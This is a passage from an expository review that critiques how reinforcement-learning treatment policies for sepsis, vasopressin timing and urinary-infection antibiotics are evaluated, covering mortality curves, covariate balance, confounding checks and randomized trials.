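Before learning a policy, Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into clusters, as the AI Clinician's developers had done. The clustering algorithm starts from a random guess, so they reran it from four other starting points with the same data and the same number of clusters, 100. The new policies matched the first one's treatment only 26% of the time (±5 percentage points). When they used 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%.

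Two policies choosing at random among 25 equally likely options would agree 4% of the time, so these policies had learned something in common. Only exact matches counted as agreement, so some of the disagreements may have been between neighbouring doses. Still, a patient's recommended dose depended heavily on a random number with no medical meaning. The gap between the recommended and recorded doses did too, because two policies that recommend different doses cannot both match what the doctor gave. Any report of how far a policy departs from clinicians' decisions should therefore also include how much its recommendations change when it is retrained.

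### A curve that seemed to vindicate the policy

Because importance sampling is complicated and unreliable over long stays, many researchers use a simpler test, plotting the death rate against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, trained two neural networks on the records of 17,898 sepsis patients. For each four-hour step in the test set, they subtracted the dose given from the dose recommended. They then grouped the steps by the size of this gap and calculated the share of each group that came from patients who died in hospital.

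Deaths were generally lowest where the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given was zero, and rose as the gap grew. Raghu and colleagues describe the low point as "indicating the validity of the learned policy". The reasoning is that if patients did worse when doctors gave more or less than the recommended dose, that dose would seem to be the right one.

Only one of the four curves, the second network's curve for fluids, had no low point at zero. Deaths fell as the recommended dose rose above the given one, and Raghu and colleagues concluded that this network had learned a weaker fluid policy. Yet their other method, a doubly robust estimate, put mortality at 11.2% for this network, compared with 12.8% for the first network and 13.9% for the physicians. The paper's main claim, a reduction of 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points, comes from the network with the worse fluid curve. The two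 tests contradicted each other, and nothing in the records could show which was right.

### Bad policies produce the same curve

Gottesman and colleagues drew the mortality curve for their own learned policy and found the same U shape. They then drew it for a policy of random doses and a policy of never treating anyone. Mortality was again lowest when the policy's dose was close to the clinician's, and it rose as the difference grew. For vasopressors, the three policies' results were indistinguishable.

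For the policy of never treating, the recommended dose is always zero, so the gap is the dose the patient received. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, who die more often, so the mortality curve would rise even if the drugs had no effect.

The other policies produce similar curves because of how researchers group the doses. They usually divide doses into five levels by quantile, which puts the lower levels close together near zero. In the records used by Tan and colleagues, for example, the three lower non-zero fluid levels all lie below 520 millilitres per four hours, while the top level has no upper limit. On a graph wide enough to show the largest doses, recommending one of the lower levels looks almost the same as recommending nothing.

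In an invented example with 1,000 patients, doctors gave each patient no drug, a low dose of 1 unit or a high dose of 10 units, depending on how ill the patient was.

| Dose given | Patients | Deaths | Gap if the policy is "no drug" | Gap if the policy is "1 unit for everyone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 40 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 100 | 15 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | −10 | −9 |

If the graph groups gaps into bands five units wide, the first two rows fall in the band around zero under both policies, where 55 of 900 patients (6%) died. The third row falls in the band around −10, where 40% died. The two policies therefore have identical curves even though they give opposite advice on whether to use the drug.

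The example covers only patients who received more than the policy recommended, but the other arm of the U can arise in much the same way. If a learned policy recommends very high doses mainly for patients who look very ill, large positive gaps will occur mainly among those patients, and many of them will die whatever dose they get.

Narrower bands would separate the low doses but leave very few patients in the high-dose bands. Gottesman and colleagues recommend avoiding the curve altogether and would rather have clinicians examine the policy's recommendations directly. They also suggest finding out which patient features best predict that the policy and the doctor will disagree. That could reveal, for example, a policy that departs from practice only when a particular test result is missing, which no curve would show.

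### The curve in later work

The AI Clinician's developers reported in 2018 that deaths were lowest when doctors' doses matched its recommendations, and researchers have since judged a rule for starting vasopressin partly by comparing deaths in the same way. Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) still use the mortality curve in *medDreamer*, which presents a system that learns to simulate patients from hospital records and trains its policy partly on the simulations. They write that the curve, which plots deaths against the gap between doctors' treatment and the policy's recommendations, "should be a v-shape" for a good policy, with the fewest deaths where the two agree.

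Xu and colleagues improved on the original test by drawing separate curves for patients with SOFA scores of 5 or less, 6 to 14, and 15 or more. The first two groups showed the V. Separating the groups removes the crudest form of the problem, in which mildly ill patients fill the middle of the graph and dying patients fill the edges. But patients with scores of 6 and 14 are very different, and doctors also adjust doses to differences within each group, which could produce the V.

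The pattern did not hold in the sickest group. Xu and colleagues suggest that severe cases are complex and that doctors' current treatment of them may be suboptimal. That may be true, but this reasoning means no result could count against the policy. Finding the fewest deaths where doctors agree with the policy would support it, while any other result could be blamed on the doctors. The sickest patients are also those a bad recommendation would harm most. The policy never recommended more vasopressor than these patients' doctors gave, so its curve could show only what happened to patients who received the recommended dose or more.

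The system's estimated mortality for sepsis was 14.25%, while the 95% confidence interval for the clinicians' mortality was 22.1% to 24.8%. The published interval for the system's estimate starts at 14.6%, above the estimate itself, so at least one of the published figures is wrong.

Closer agreement between doctors and a policy can accompany higher or lower mortality, depending on where the policy departs from practice. In a 2026 study of sedation, Romero-Hernández and Camara compared their policy for reducing pain alone with their policy for reducing both pain and deaths. Among the test patients, mortality tended to be higher when doctors agreed more closely with the pain-only policy (a rank correlation of 0.119) but lower when they agreed more closely with the joint policy (−0.316). Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less pain.

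Romero-Hernández and Camara take this as evidence that including survival as a goal leads to safer policies. Their analysis also suggests another possible explanation. The more additional illnesses patients had, the more the joint policy's doses differed from the doctors' doses, while the pain-only policy tended to reinforce the dosing patterns typical of such patients.

Suppose 5% of patients with few other illnesses die, compared with 30% of patients with many. If a policy copies the doctors for the first group and departs from them for the second, mortality will be 5% where it agrees with them and 30% where it disagrees, and a policy that does the reverse will produce the opposite pattern. Neither policy has treated anyone, and the result would be the same if the drugs made no difference to survival. Training a policy to prevent deaths could easily produce the first pattern, because the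 algorithm learns to avoid the doses that dying patients received. Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge that doctors' reasons for choosing a dose may have distorted their results, and they describe the correlations as preliminary and not causal.

### What adjusting for severity repairs

Tan and colleagues went further than a curve. They used regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one variable while holding others fixed:

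outcome(*i*) = constant + *b* × distance(*i*) + effects of age, SOFA score, other illnesses, lactate, shock index and ventilation + error

For deaths, the regression uses the version of this formula that predicts odds. The distance is the average gap between the policy's doses and the doctor's over the patient's stay, and *b* is how much the outcome changes as that distance grows. The regression compares patients who had the same recorded severity at the start, which corrects the most obvious fault of the mortality curve.

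They trained their main policy on a language model's ratings of discharge summaries. Using records from Boston and then Amsterdam, they compared it with other policies, including one trained only to prevent deaths and one that chose doses at random. The table shows the change in each outcome for a one-standard-deviation increase in distance.

| Outcome | Policy trained on summaries | Policy trained on deaths | Random policy |
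|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of death, Boston | × 1.62 | × 1.65 | × 0.99 |
| Odds of death, Amsterdam | × 1.72 | × 1.79 | × 1.27 |
| Days free of organ support in the first week, Boston | −0.84 | −0.62 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock resolved, Boston | +7.8 | +5.1 | −4.2 |

The random policy is a useful check because agreeing with random doses can't help patients. If the adjustment had removed all the distortion, distance from the random policy should make no difference to outcomes. It made none for deaths in Boston, but greater distance was associated with 27% higher odds of death in Amsterdam and faster recovery from shock in Boston. All the random policy's results except the one for deaths in Boston are statistically significant. Tan and colleagues call the results weak or inconsistent. They do differ in direction, but a difference of more than four hours in recovery from shock is not much smaller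 than the five hours found for the policy trained on deaths.

Distance from a random policy can matter because it depends on the dose the doctor gave. With five dose levels numbered 0 to 4, a patient who received level 0 or 4 is on average two levels away from a random choice, while one who received level 2 is only 1.2 levels away. The random policy separates patients on extreme doses from those on moderate ones, and these groups differ in how ill they are. The results from Boston and Amsterdam differed in direction, which would happen if more of the patients on extreme doses were getting no drug in Boston and more were getting high doses in Amsterdam.

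Some outcomes also overlap with the distance itself. Tan and colleagues count a patient as in shock whenever the patient is on a vasopressor, and a day on a vasopressor cannot count as free of organ support. Patients who receive much more vasopressor than a cautious policy recommends are therefore far from that policy and, by definition, score badly on both outcomes. The average amount of drug given per time step, the outcome for which the policy trained on summaries stood out most, overlaps with distance in the same way.

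Timing is a harder problem, because the regression adjusts for how ill patients were at the start, but the distance covers up to 72 hours. Suppose two patients arrive with the same scores. One recovers, while the other deteriorates on the second day, receives large vasopressor doses and dies. The second patient ends up further from a low-dose policy because of the deterioration, and adjusting for the scores at arrival cannot correct for that.

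Adding later scores to the regression would create a new error, because earlier treatment affects those scores. If early fluids prevented organ failure in some patients, comparing only patients with equal organ failure on the second day would hide that benefit. No adjustment can account for what the records leave out, such as a nurse's impression that a patient was fading. Tan and colleagues call their results associations and say the results do not show that a policy is the best one.

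### Does weighting make the patients comparable?

Weighting patients step by step is the standard way to adjust for severity that changes during treatment. If the weights are right, groups that received different treatments should have similar recorded features after weighting, as they would in a randomized trial. Epidemiologists routinely check this property, called covariate balance. In July 2026, Spear, Pope and Sebire applied the check to the sepsis problem in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* and noted that earlier studies of sepsis policies had not.

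They used the standard set-up of up to 18 four-hour steps and 25 dose combinations, and trained models to predict which combination doctors would choose. They used these predictions to calculate weights, then compared the average features of patients who received different sequences of treatment. They divided each difference by a measure of its statistical noise and looked for values below 0.25, a common threshold for acceptable balance. Because that threshold was developed for a slightly different formula, they also checked whether weighting at least gave better balance than no weighting.

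The balance never reached the threshold. In the test data, weighting improved balance for only the first two steps, which cover the first eight of a possible 72 hours. After that, the weighted groups were less alike than the unweighted ones. With 25 options at each step, there are 625 possible sequences after two steps and 15,625 after three, which is close to the number of patients in a typical sepsis dataset. By the later steps, some weights were so large that the computer could not store their variance.

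The usual remedies for large weights made balance look better than it was. Researchers often cap the weights, and with capping, balance appeared to improve at every step. Spear and colleagues showed that the improvement at later steps was an artefact. If the cap is 1,000 and doctors chose each dose with a probability of one half, every weight would reach 1,024 after ten steps and be reduced to 1,000. When all patients have the same weight, the result is the same as without weighting. Dividing by the sum of the weights had a similar effect, because so few patients shared any one sequence.

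Spear and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. Either the models of doctors' choices are wrong or incomplete, which probably biases existing policy evaluations, or the check is too noisy to use over so many steps. In both cases, they argue, nobody can currently call these sepsis studies statistically robust.

A third possibility, which weakens the case for bias, is that poor balance after the first step partly reflects the effects of treatment. At each step, the check compares the current condition of patients who have already had different treatments. Even in a perfect randomized trial, patients given a vasopressor for eight hours should have higher blood pressure than patients given none, because the drug raises it, and the check would count that difference as imbalance.

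Good balance could not rule out hidden confounding, although Spear and colleagues also present the check as a test for it. Weights based on the recorded features can balance those features even if doctors were also responding to something unrecorded.

The number of comparable patients collapses however one reads the balance scores, which agrees with what Gottesman and colleagues found by counting weights. Weighting worked better on simpler problems. When Spear and colleagues considered only the five fluid levels, it improved balance for four steps in the test data instead of two. When they also limited each patient's record to the first five steps, it improved balance at all five. Those five steps cover one drug for 20 hours, much less than the sepsis policies try to manage.

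## A vasopressin rule that would treat 87% of patients instead of 31%

An earlier study of septic shock had already limited the choice to one drug. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a rule for when to add vasopressin for patients already on norepinephrine.

Norepinephrine is the standard first vasopressor. Vasopressin is a hormone that narrows blood vessels through a different mechanism, and guidelines suggest adding it when norepinephrine alone does not raise blood pressure enough. They set no firm norepinephrine dose at which to add it, but note that some doctors do so when the dose reaches 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min).

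### Hourly decisions and a mixed reward

Kalimouttou and colleagues derived the rule from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and set aside another 628 from the same hospitals for internal validation. They also applied it to 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals. For each hour after shock begins, up to 120 hours, the rule uses 14 measurements and returns "start vasopressin" or "do not start". It does not determine the dose or when to stop the drug.

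The reward combined survival to hospital discharge with changes in blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) use OVISS as the worked example in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians. They report that a death subtracted 20 points and a fall in the norepinephrine dose added 1. They warn that such small rewards can add up over many hours and outweigh the penalty for death.

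Discounting makes this more likely, because each hour of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%. If a death in hour 100 is penalized in that hour, the 20-point penalty counts for only 7.4 points (20 × 0.99⁹⁹) at the start of the stay. Eight early hours with a falling norepinephrine dose would offset that.

Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, so giving it can increase the reward whether or not the patient lives. This may partly explain why the rule recommends it so widely.

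### How many patients would change treatment

In the external data, doctors started vasopressin in 31% of patients. Under the rule, they would have started it in 87%. Doses in the table are in µg/kg/min.

| Dataset | Patients | Treated by doctors | Treated under the rule | Median norepinephrine dose at start (doctors, rule) | Median hours from shock to start (doctors, rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
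| One Boston hospital | 3,056 | 49% | 87% | 0.28, 0.16 | 4, 5 |
| 208 hospitals across the US | 910 | 20% | 89% | 0.68, 0.35 | 6, 3 |
| 18 hospitals in Pennsylvania | 6,251 | 24% | 87% | 0.60, 0.20 | 6, 4 |
| All | 10,217 | 31% | 87% | 0.37, 0.20 | 5, 4 |

The rule would give vasopressin to almost the same share of patients everywhere, while doctors gave it to between 20% and 49%. An article in CHEST Physician, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, attributes such variation to local habits, local resources and imprecise guidelines. How far the rule departs from doctors' decisions therefore depends largely on the hospital. In Boston, it would raise the share of patients on vasopressin by 38 percentage points and start the drug slightly later than doctors did. In the 208-hospital dataset, it would raise the share by 70 points.

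The medians describe different groups of patients. The doctors' figures cover the 3,186 patients they gave vasopressin, while the rule's cover 8,884, most of whom never received it. The drop from 0.37 to 0.20 therefore does not mean that a typical treated patient would have started vasopressin at about half the norepinephrine dose.

The increase from 3,186 to 8,884 treated patients puts the switch rate at 56% or more. It is higher if the rule would also withhold vasopressin from some patients who received it. Kalimouttou and colleagues report 2,362 patients for whom the doctors started vasopressin and the rule recommended it at some point. They give this number alongside the external results without naming the cohort. If all 2,362 are external patients, the full breakdown is:

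| | Rule recommends vasopressin | Rule never recommends it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors started vasopressin | 2,362 | 824 | 3,186 |
| Doctors never started it | 6,522 | 509 | 7,031 |
| Total | 8,884 | 1,333 | 10,217 |

The rule would then give vasopressin to 6,522 patients who didn't receive it and withhold it from 824 who did, a switch rate of about 72%. If some of the 2,362 patients came from the California hospitals, fewer external patients would have received vasopressin under both the clinicians' decisions and the rule, and the switch rate would be higher.

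The doctors and the rule also often disagreed about when to start, choosing the same hour for only 338 of the 2,362 patients, or 14%. They agreed not to treat another 509, so they fully agreed on 847 patients, about 8% of the external cohort. Requiring the same hour is strict, because starting an hour earlier or later may make little difference to a patient. But the middle half of the doctors' starting times ranged from 1 to 14 hours after shock began, so many of the gaps were probably much longer than an hour.

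Oddly, the rule recommends vasopressin for 93% of the patients who never received it, but for only 74% of those who did. This may be partly because blood pressure tends to rise and the norepinephrine dose to fall once a doctor starts vasopressin, so the rule may not recommend starting it later in the same record. Doctors may therefore have treated some of the 824 patients before the rule would have.

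### What counts as agreement

To relate the rule to survival, Kalimouttou and colleagues compared the doctor's action with the rule's recommendation in every hour and called the hour concordant if the two matched. This includes hours when the rule recommended waiting and the doctor waited. Suppose a patient stays for 40 hours, and the rule recommends vasopressin from hour 5 onwards.

| What the doctor does | Hours that match, out of 40 |
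|---|---|
| Starts vasopressin in hour 5 | 40 |
| Starts it in hour 15 | 30 |
| Never starts it | 4 |

If "start" applies to every hour from hour 5 onward, a doctor who starts ten hours late still agrees with the rule in 30 of the 40 hours. If it applies only to hour 5, even a doctor who never gives vasopressin agrees in 39. The article calls the two options "start vasopressin" and "do not start vasopressin", which could mean either.

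After adjustment, the odds of death were lower for hours when treatment matched the rule than for hours when it did not (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Few patients were treated according to the rule throughout. As a rough guide, applying the same reduction to whole stays would lower the average death rate in the external data from 41% to between 34% and 36%, depending on how the hourly figure is converted.

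The rule recommended vasopressin much more often than doctors gave it, so in most mismatched hours the rule probably recommended the drug and the doctor had not started it. The rule relied most on time since shock onset, SOFA score, norepinephrine dose and lactate. If it tends to recommend vasopressin as these get worse, the mismatched hours will come from sicker patients, which is the same problem as with the mortality curve. Kalimouttou and colleagues used weights to adjust for this, but the weights only account for differences that were recorded.

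### How firm the estimates are

Weighted importance sampling estimated the rule's reward at 31 points above the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). Kalimouttou and colleagues also give a difference for each of the five parts of the reward. These add up to 149, so they must be on different scales from the total. The points have no clinical unit, so the difference of 29 for mortality does not mean 29 lives.

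The estimate may also rest on few patients. If the rule gives a definite yes or no each hour, only the 847 patients whose treatment fully matched the rule would count toward the estimate. Of these, 509 never received vasopressin, which leaves 338 who provide direct evidence on when to start it.

In the internal validation set, the difference in reward between the rule and the doctors was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129. With only 628 patients, this suggests an imprecise estimate more than a failure of the rule. Still, it is unclear whether the rule beats the doctors even at the hospitals where it was trained.

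Kalimouttou and colleagues also repeated the survival analysis under different assumptions:

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death in concordant hours |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Adding hospital and unit features, Pennsylvania patients | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Discounting rewards by 5% an hour instead of 1% | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Equal weights for all parts of the reward | Not significant |
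| Two-hour steps | Not significant |

The weaker result with heavier discounting is easy to explain. At 5% an hour, a death in hour 100 takes only about 0.1 points off the score at the start of the stay, so the algorithm gains very little by preventing it. Equal weights also make death less important. The result with two-hour steps is harder to explain, because the goal stays the same and only the timing becomes coarser. A result that is not significant does not prove there is no benefit, but if the rule's advantage depends on choosing the right hour, it may disappear in a busy hospital.

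The apparent benefit also disappeared among patients whose doctors had started vasopressin within 12 hours, so it must come mainly from patients who received vasopressin later or not at all. Doctors' unrecorded reasons for waiting could matter most for these patients.

### Three checks for hidden confounding

The E-value measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain an association entirely. For a harmful association with a risk ratio *R*, it is

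E-value = *R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1))

To calculate the E-value for a protective association, one first inverts the odds ratio. Because death is common here, the usual approximation then takes the square root. So 0.81 becomes √(1/0.81), or 1.11, and the E-value is 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11), or about 1.46, as Kalimouttou and colleagues report. A hidden factor could account for the whole association if it made death 1.46 times as likely and was 1.46 times as common when doctors departed from the rule. For the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, the same calculation gives only 1.27.

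A false benefit requires a factor that makes death more likely and adherence to the rule less likely, such as an infection that surgeons have not managed to drain. Kalimouttou and colleagues instead describe the necessary factor as one that increases both, which would make the rule look worse than it is. The data did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly have an effect of this size.

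Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran two falsification tests, which look for associations that should not exist. In one, agreement with the rule did not predict dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). But being sicker does not make a patient more likely to die in an odd-numbered hour, so even a badly confounded analysis would probably pass this test.

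The other test replaced the rule with one that starts vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock. Agreement with this rule showed no link with mortality (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This is a weak test for confounding, because starting vasopressin at two hours could itself help or harm patients, but it is more useful for comparing treatment rules. Giving vasopressin early to everyone showed no benefit, so the OVISS rule's advantage, if real, depends on when it starts the drug in each patient.

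The kidney results are another reason for doubt. The odds of a patient needing dialysis or similar support were less than half as high in hours when treatment matched the rule (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49), a very large effect for changing the timing of one drug. VANISH, an earlier randomized trial of early vasopressin, found no increase in days free of kidney failure, although it could not rule out an important effect.

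### Is the benefit plausible?

Murray and colleagues end their framework with a "gut check" of whether a result fits with trials and clinical experience. Pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs in septic shock give a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Murray and colleagues conclude that the OVISS benefit is larger than expected and call for caution. The rough conversion above gives OVISS a relative risk of about 0.85 to 0.88, near the favourable end of that interval. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, and good timing could make a drug work better than it does on average.

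Some older evidence supports earlier use. In the VASST trial, summarised by NEJM Clinician, researchers randomly assigned 778 patients with septic shock to low-dose vasopressin or norepinephrine. Later analysis suggested that vasopressin helped patients with less severe shock, who were receiving under 15 µg of norepinephrine a minute. For a 75-kilogram patient, that threshold is 0.2 µg/kg/min, the same as the median dose at which the OVISS rule starts vasopressin. But the evidence that vasopressin's effect differed between less and more severe shock was weak (*p* = 0.10).

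Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that the rule might save lives by replacing a hormone that patients in septic shock lack, or by sparing them the side effects of high norepinephrine doses. They also suggest that earlier vasopressin may reflect closer monitoring by doctors. This last explanation undermines the case for the rule, because if patients survived thanks to closer monitoring, software that prompted a less attentive team to start vasopressin would not reproduce the effect.

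Murray and colleagues also criticise the simple rules used for comparison, which would delay vasopressin in many patients and are therefore easy to outperform. These rules started vasopressin when lactate exceeded 4 mmol/L, when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, or when mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg at least 12 hours after the onset of shock. All three had worse results than the doctors' decisions. Murray and colleagues propose fairer thresholds, such as a norepinephrine dose above 0.25 µg/kg/min or six hours of shock. Comparing the learned rule with these would show whether hospitals need it or could get the same result from a simple threshold in a protocol.

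Murray and colleagues see the 14 measurements as another weakness. Like the AI Clinician, the rule uses only the patient's current state, so it may treat a patient whose lactate is rising the same way as one whose lactate has just fallen to the same level, although doctors usually care about the difference. Murray and colleagues also credit the study for its three external datasets and many sensitivity analyses, without which several of these weaknesses would be invisible.

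Kalimouttou and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They acknowledge that confounding may have obscured the rule's effects and that the study did not fully capture clinicians' subjective judgements. They call for randomized trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. Lesnick, summarising the study for emergency physicians on the website JournalFeed, called it interesting but not practice-changing.

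### Other observational studies disagree

*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used two of the databases on which OVISS had been validated. It compared patients who received norepinephrine alone in the first three hours of shock with those who also received vasopressin, adjusting for 24 recorded features with a doubly robust method. In the Boston data, the estimated effect of adding vasopressin on mortality was +1.6 percentage points (interval −7.8 to +5.5).

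The results by norepinephrine dose conflict with the OVISS rule. Below 0.25 µg/kg/min, where the rule makes more than half of its recommendations to start vasopressin, early vasopressin was associated with 7.3 percentage points higher mortality (interval −0.5 to +15.6). At higher doses, it was associated with 4.9 points lower mortality (−20.1 to −0.5). Zhang and colleagues also estimated that mortality would be 48.3% if everyone received early vasopressin, compared with 47.3% under the doctors' own decisions.

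These estimates are no more reliable than those of OVISS. Doctors tend to add vasopressin when patients deteriorate, and the patients who received it had started on more than twice as much norepinephrine as the others. The E-value for the overall comparison was only 1.24, so fairly weak unmeasured confounding could explain the result. Zhang and colleagues say the result is not evidence for or against current guidelines. They also cite observational work that favours early vasopressin, including a 2025 meta-analysis that found a relative risk of death of 0.84 for early versus late starts, though with low certainty.

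A smaller study shows that an association between adherence and survival can reveal little about a threshold. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min and not before. Of the patients whose doctors followed the protocol, 30.6% died in hospital, compared with 52.6% of the rest. After adjustment, departing from the protocol was still associated with 2.27 times the odds of death (interval 1.08 to 4.85).

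But the protocol-adherent group included patients whose shock was too mild to call for vasopressin. The published percentages imply that 57 patients were treated outside the protocol. Doctors started vasopressin early in 19 and withheld it from 38 who had reached the threshold. Since 54 patients received vasopressin in total, about 35 received it on schedule. The other 63 patients in the adherent group apparently never needed enough norepinephrine to qualify. Most of the adherent group therefore had milder shock, while two-thirds of the other group had reached high doses of norepinephrine. The study adjusted for SOFA score and other measures of severity, but de Nadal warns that confounding may remain.

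Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, developed in 9 of the 19 patients who started vasopressin early and 5 of the 38 whose doctors withheld it. These numbers are too small to establish a risk, but the OVISS reward included no penalty for such side effects.

*Vasopressin Initiation as a Second-Line VasoPressor in Early Septic Shock (VISPSS)* compared 73 patients who started vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose below 0.25 µg/kg/min with 73 similar patients who started later. The early group came off vasopressors after a median of 88.8 hours and the late group after 86.7, a difference easily explained by chance. A separate analysis in the study linked starting within four hours to faster recovery from shock. In this small dataset, the apparent benefit of starting early therefore depended on whether "early" was defined by dose or by time.

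### A randomized trial of early and late starts

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the VASSPR trial, which tested the timing of vasopressin directly. At 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, the recommended threshold for starting vasopressin alternated monthly between the equivalent of 0.1 and 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, in an order randomized for each hospital. Ordering software and pop-up prompts encouraged the current threshold, but doctors could depart from it for any patient.

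The trial enrolled 3,959 adults between February 2024 and July 2025. *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (Europa Press, 2026) reports no significant difference between the groups in survival or other measures of recovery over 28 days. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the early strategy. *Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, 2026) also reports no improvement in mortality or other outcomes. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before adding vasopressin.

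VASSPR was large enough to cast doubt on a general benefit of the size suggested by OVISS. Peltan and colleagues had planned for 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 percentage points in mortality. With 3,959 patients, the trial had the same chance of detecting a difference of roughly 4 points. They expected about 70% of patients to reach the lower threshold and 40% of those to die under the late strategy. If starting early multiplied the odds of death in this group by 0.81, its death rate would fall to 35%, and mortality in the whole trial would fall by about 3.5 points. The trial would more likely than not have detected that difference, though its chances were lower if doctors often ignored the thresholds.

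The trial did not test the OVISS rule itself. The middle half of the rule's recommended starts fell between norepinephrine doses of 0.08 and 0.45 µg/kg/min, so no single threshold reproduces it. The rule could have identified the right moment for each patient even if starting early makes no difference on average. But a rule that treats 87% of patients does little to select who gets the drug, so most of its benefit would have to come from timing. That is hard to believe, because the result was no longer significant with two-hour steps.

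VASSPR's data could provide a better test. Researchers could use measurements taken at enrollment to find patients for whom the OVISS rule would start vasopressin early, then compare their death rates between low-threshold and high-threshold months. The hospital's schedule determined the threshold, so a doctor's unrecorded impression of the patient could not distort the comparison. Peltan and colleagues plan to share de-identified data with other researchers on request.

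A smaller trial could also help. Find Trial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a planned 300-patient pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, in which software in the electronic health record randomly assigns each patient to early or standard vasopressin. The pilot mainly tests whether the software can produce two groups that start the drug at different norepinephrine doses. The same approach could randomly assign patients to the OVISS rule or to usual care.

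## Antibiotic choices where the result of every option is known

Laboratory tests can show whether a different drug would have worked against the bacteria causing a patient's infection. Technicians grow bacteria from the patient's urine and test them against several antibiotics, including ones the patient never took. The results can take 72 hours, according to ClinicalML, a machine-learning group at MIT, so the doctor has to choose a drug without them. Researchers can later use the recorded results to check any prescription a policy would have made.

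Members of the group and doctors in Boston did this in two studies in 2020. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues) compared several ways of learning a policy. *A decision algorithm to promote outpatient antimicrobial stewardship* (Kanjilal, Oberst and colleagues) tested one algorithm and gave a more detailed count of its changes to doctors' prescriptions.

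### Four drugs and two aims

Boominathan and colleagues used 15,806 urine samples from 13,682 women treated at two Boston hospitals. All had uncomplicated infections, meaning they were not pregnant, had a normal urinary tract and had not had recent surgery. The researchers trained their policies on samples from 2007 to 2013 and tested them on 3,941 samples from 2014 to 2016. The table shows the test samples.

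| Antibiotic | Guideline status | Share of doctors' prescriptions | Share of infections resistant to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin | First-line | 34.5% | 11.0% |
| Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | First-line | 32.0% | 19.6% |
| Ciprofloxacin | Second-line | 32.5% | 6.4% |
| Levofloxacin | Second-line | 1.0% | 6.5% |

The first-line drugs are narrow-spectrum and act on fewer kinds of bacteria. The second-line drugs are broad-spectrum and work more often, but CIDRAP's *Researchers create algorithm to improve antibiotic UTI treatment* lists tendon rupture and nerve damage among their harms, and using them heavily leads to bacteria that resist many drugs. A policy therefore has to balance avoiding drugs that the infection resists against avoiding second-line drugs.

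Ranking the drugs from narrow to broad spectrum gives only two levels here. Switching between the two first-line drugs counts as zero distance on this scale, but it can determine whether the treatment works, because the infections resistant to one drug are mostly different from those resistant to the other.

### Learning from known results

Two of the three methods that Boominathan and colleagues compared are indirect. They first predict, from a patient's history, the chance that each drug will work, and then turn the predictions into a choice. The simpler one sets a cut-off for each drug and prescribes a first-line drug if its predicted chance of working is above the cut-off. The other gives each drug a score:

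reward(*i*, drug) = *w* × [1 if the drug works for patient *i*, otherwise 0] + (1 − *w*) × [1 if it is first-line, otherwise 0]

When choosing for a new patient, the method replaces the first bracket with the predicted chance that the drug will work. Suppose *w* is 0.9, and nitrofurantoin has an 85% chance of working and ciprofloxacin 95%. Nitrofurantoin scores 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 = 0.865 and ciprofloxacin scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the policy prescribes nitrofurantoin. At this setting, the policy would make up to nine extra second-line prescriptions to prevent one ineffective treatment. A hospital that wants a different balance can change *w*.

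The direct method skips the predictions and trains the policy itself, by minimising

loss = −sum over patients and drugs of reward(*i*, drug) × log probability(*i*, drug)

where the probability is the one the policy gives to that drug. This resembles the training of the prescriptive neural networks, except that those networks learned from estimated outcomes and this policy learns from laboratory results. In a simulation where outcomes were complicated but the best treatment followed a simple rule, the direct method did much better than an indirect one. On the real patients, all three methods performed about equally well.

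### How far the policies departed from doctors

Each method produced a range of policies that balanced the two aims differently. The table shows two policies from the direct method and one method that Yelin and colleagues published in 2019, which kept each drug's share of prescriptions the same as the doctors'. The last two rows follow from the resistance rates above and do not appear in the paper.

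| Policy | Ineffective treatment | Second-line use |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Yelin's method, same mix of drugs as doctors | 10.6% | 33.6% |
| Direct method, second-line use close to doctors' | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| Direct method, almost no second-line use | 10.7% | 0.9% |
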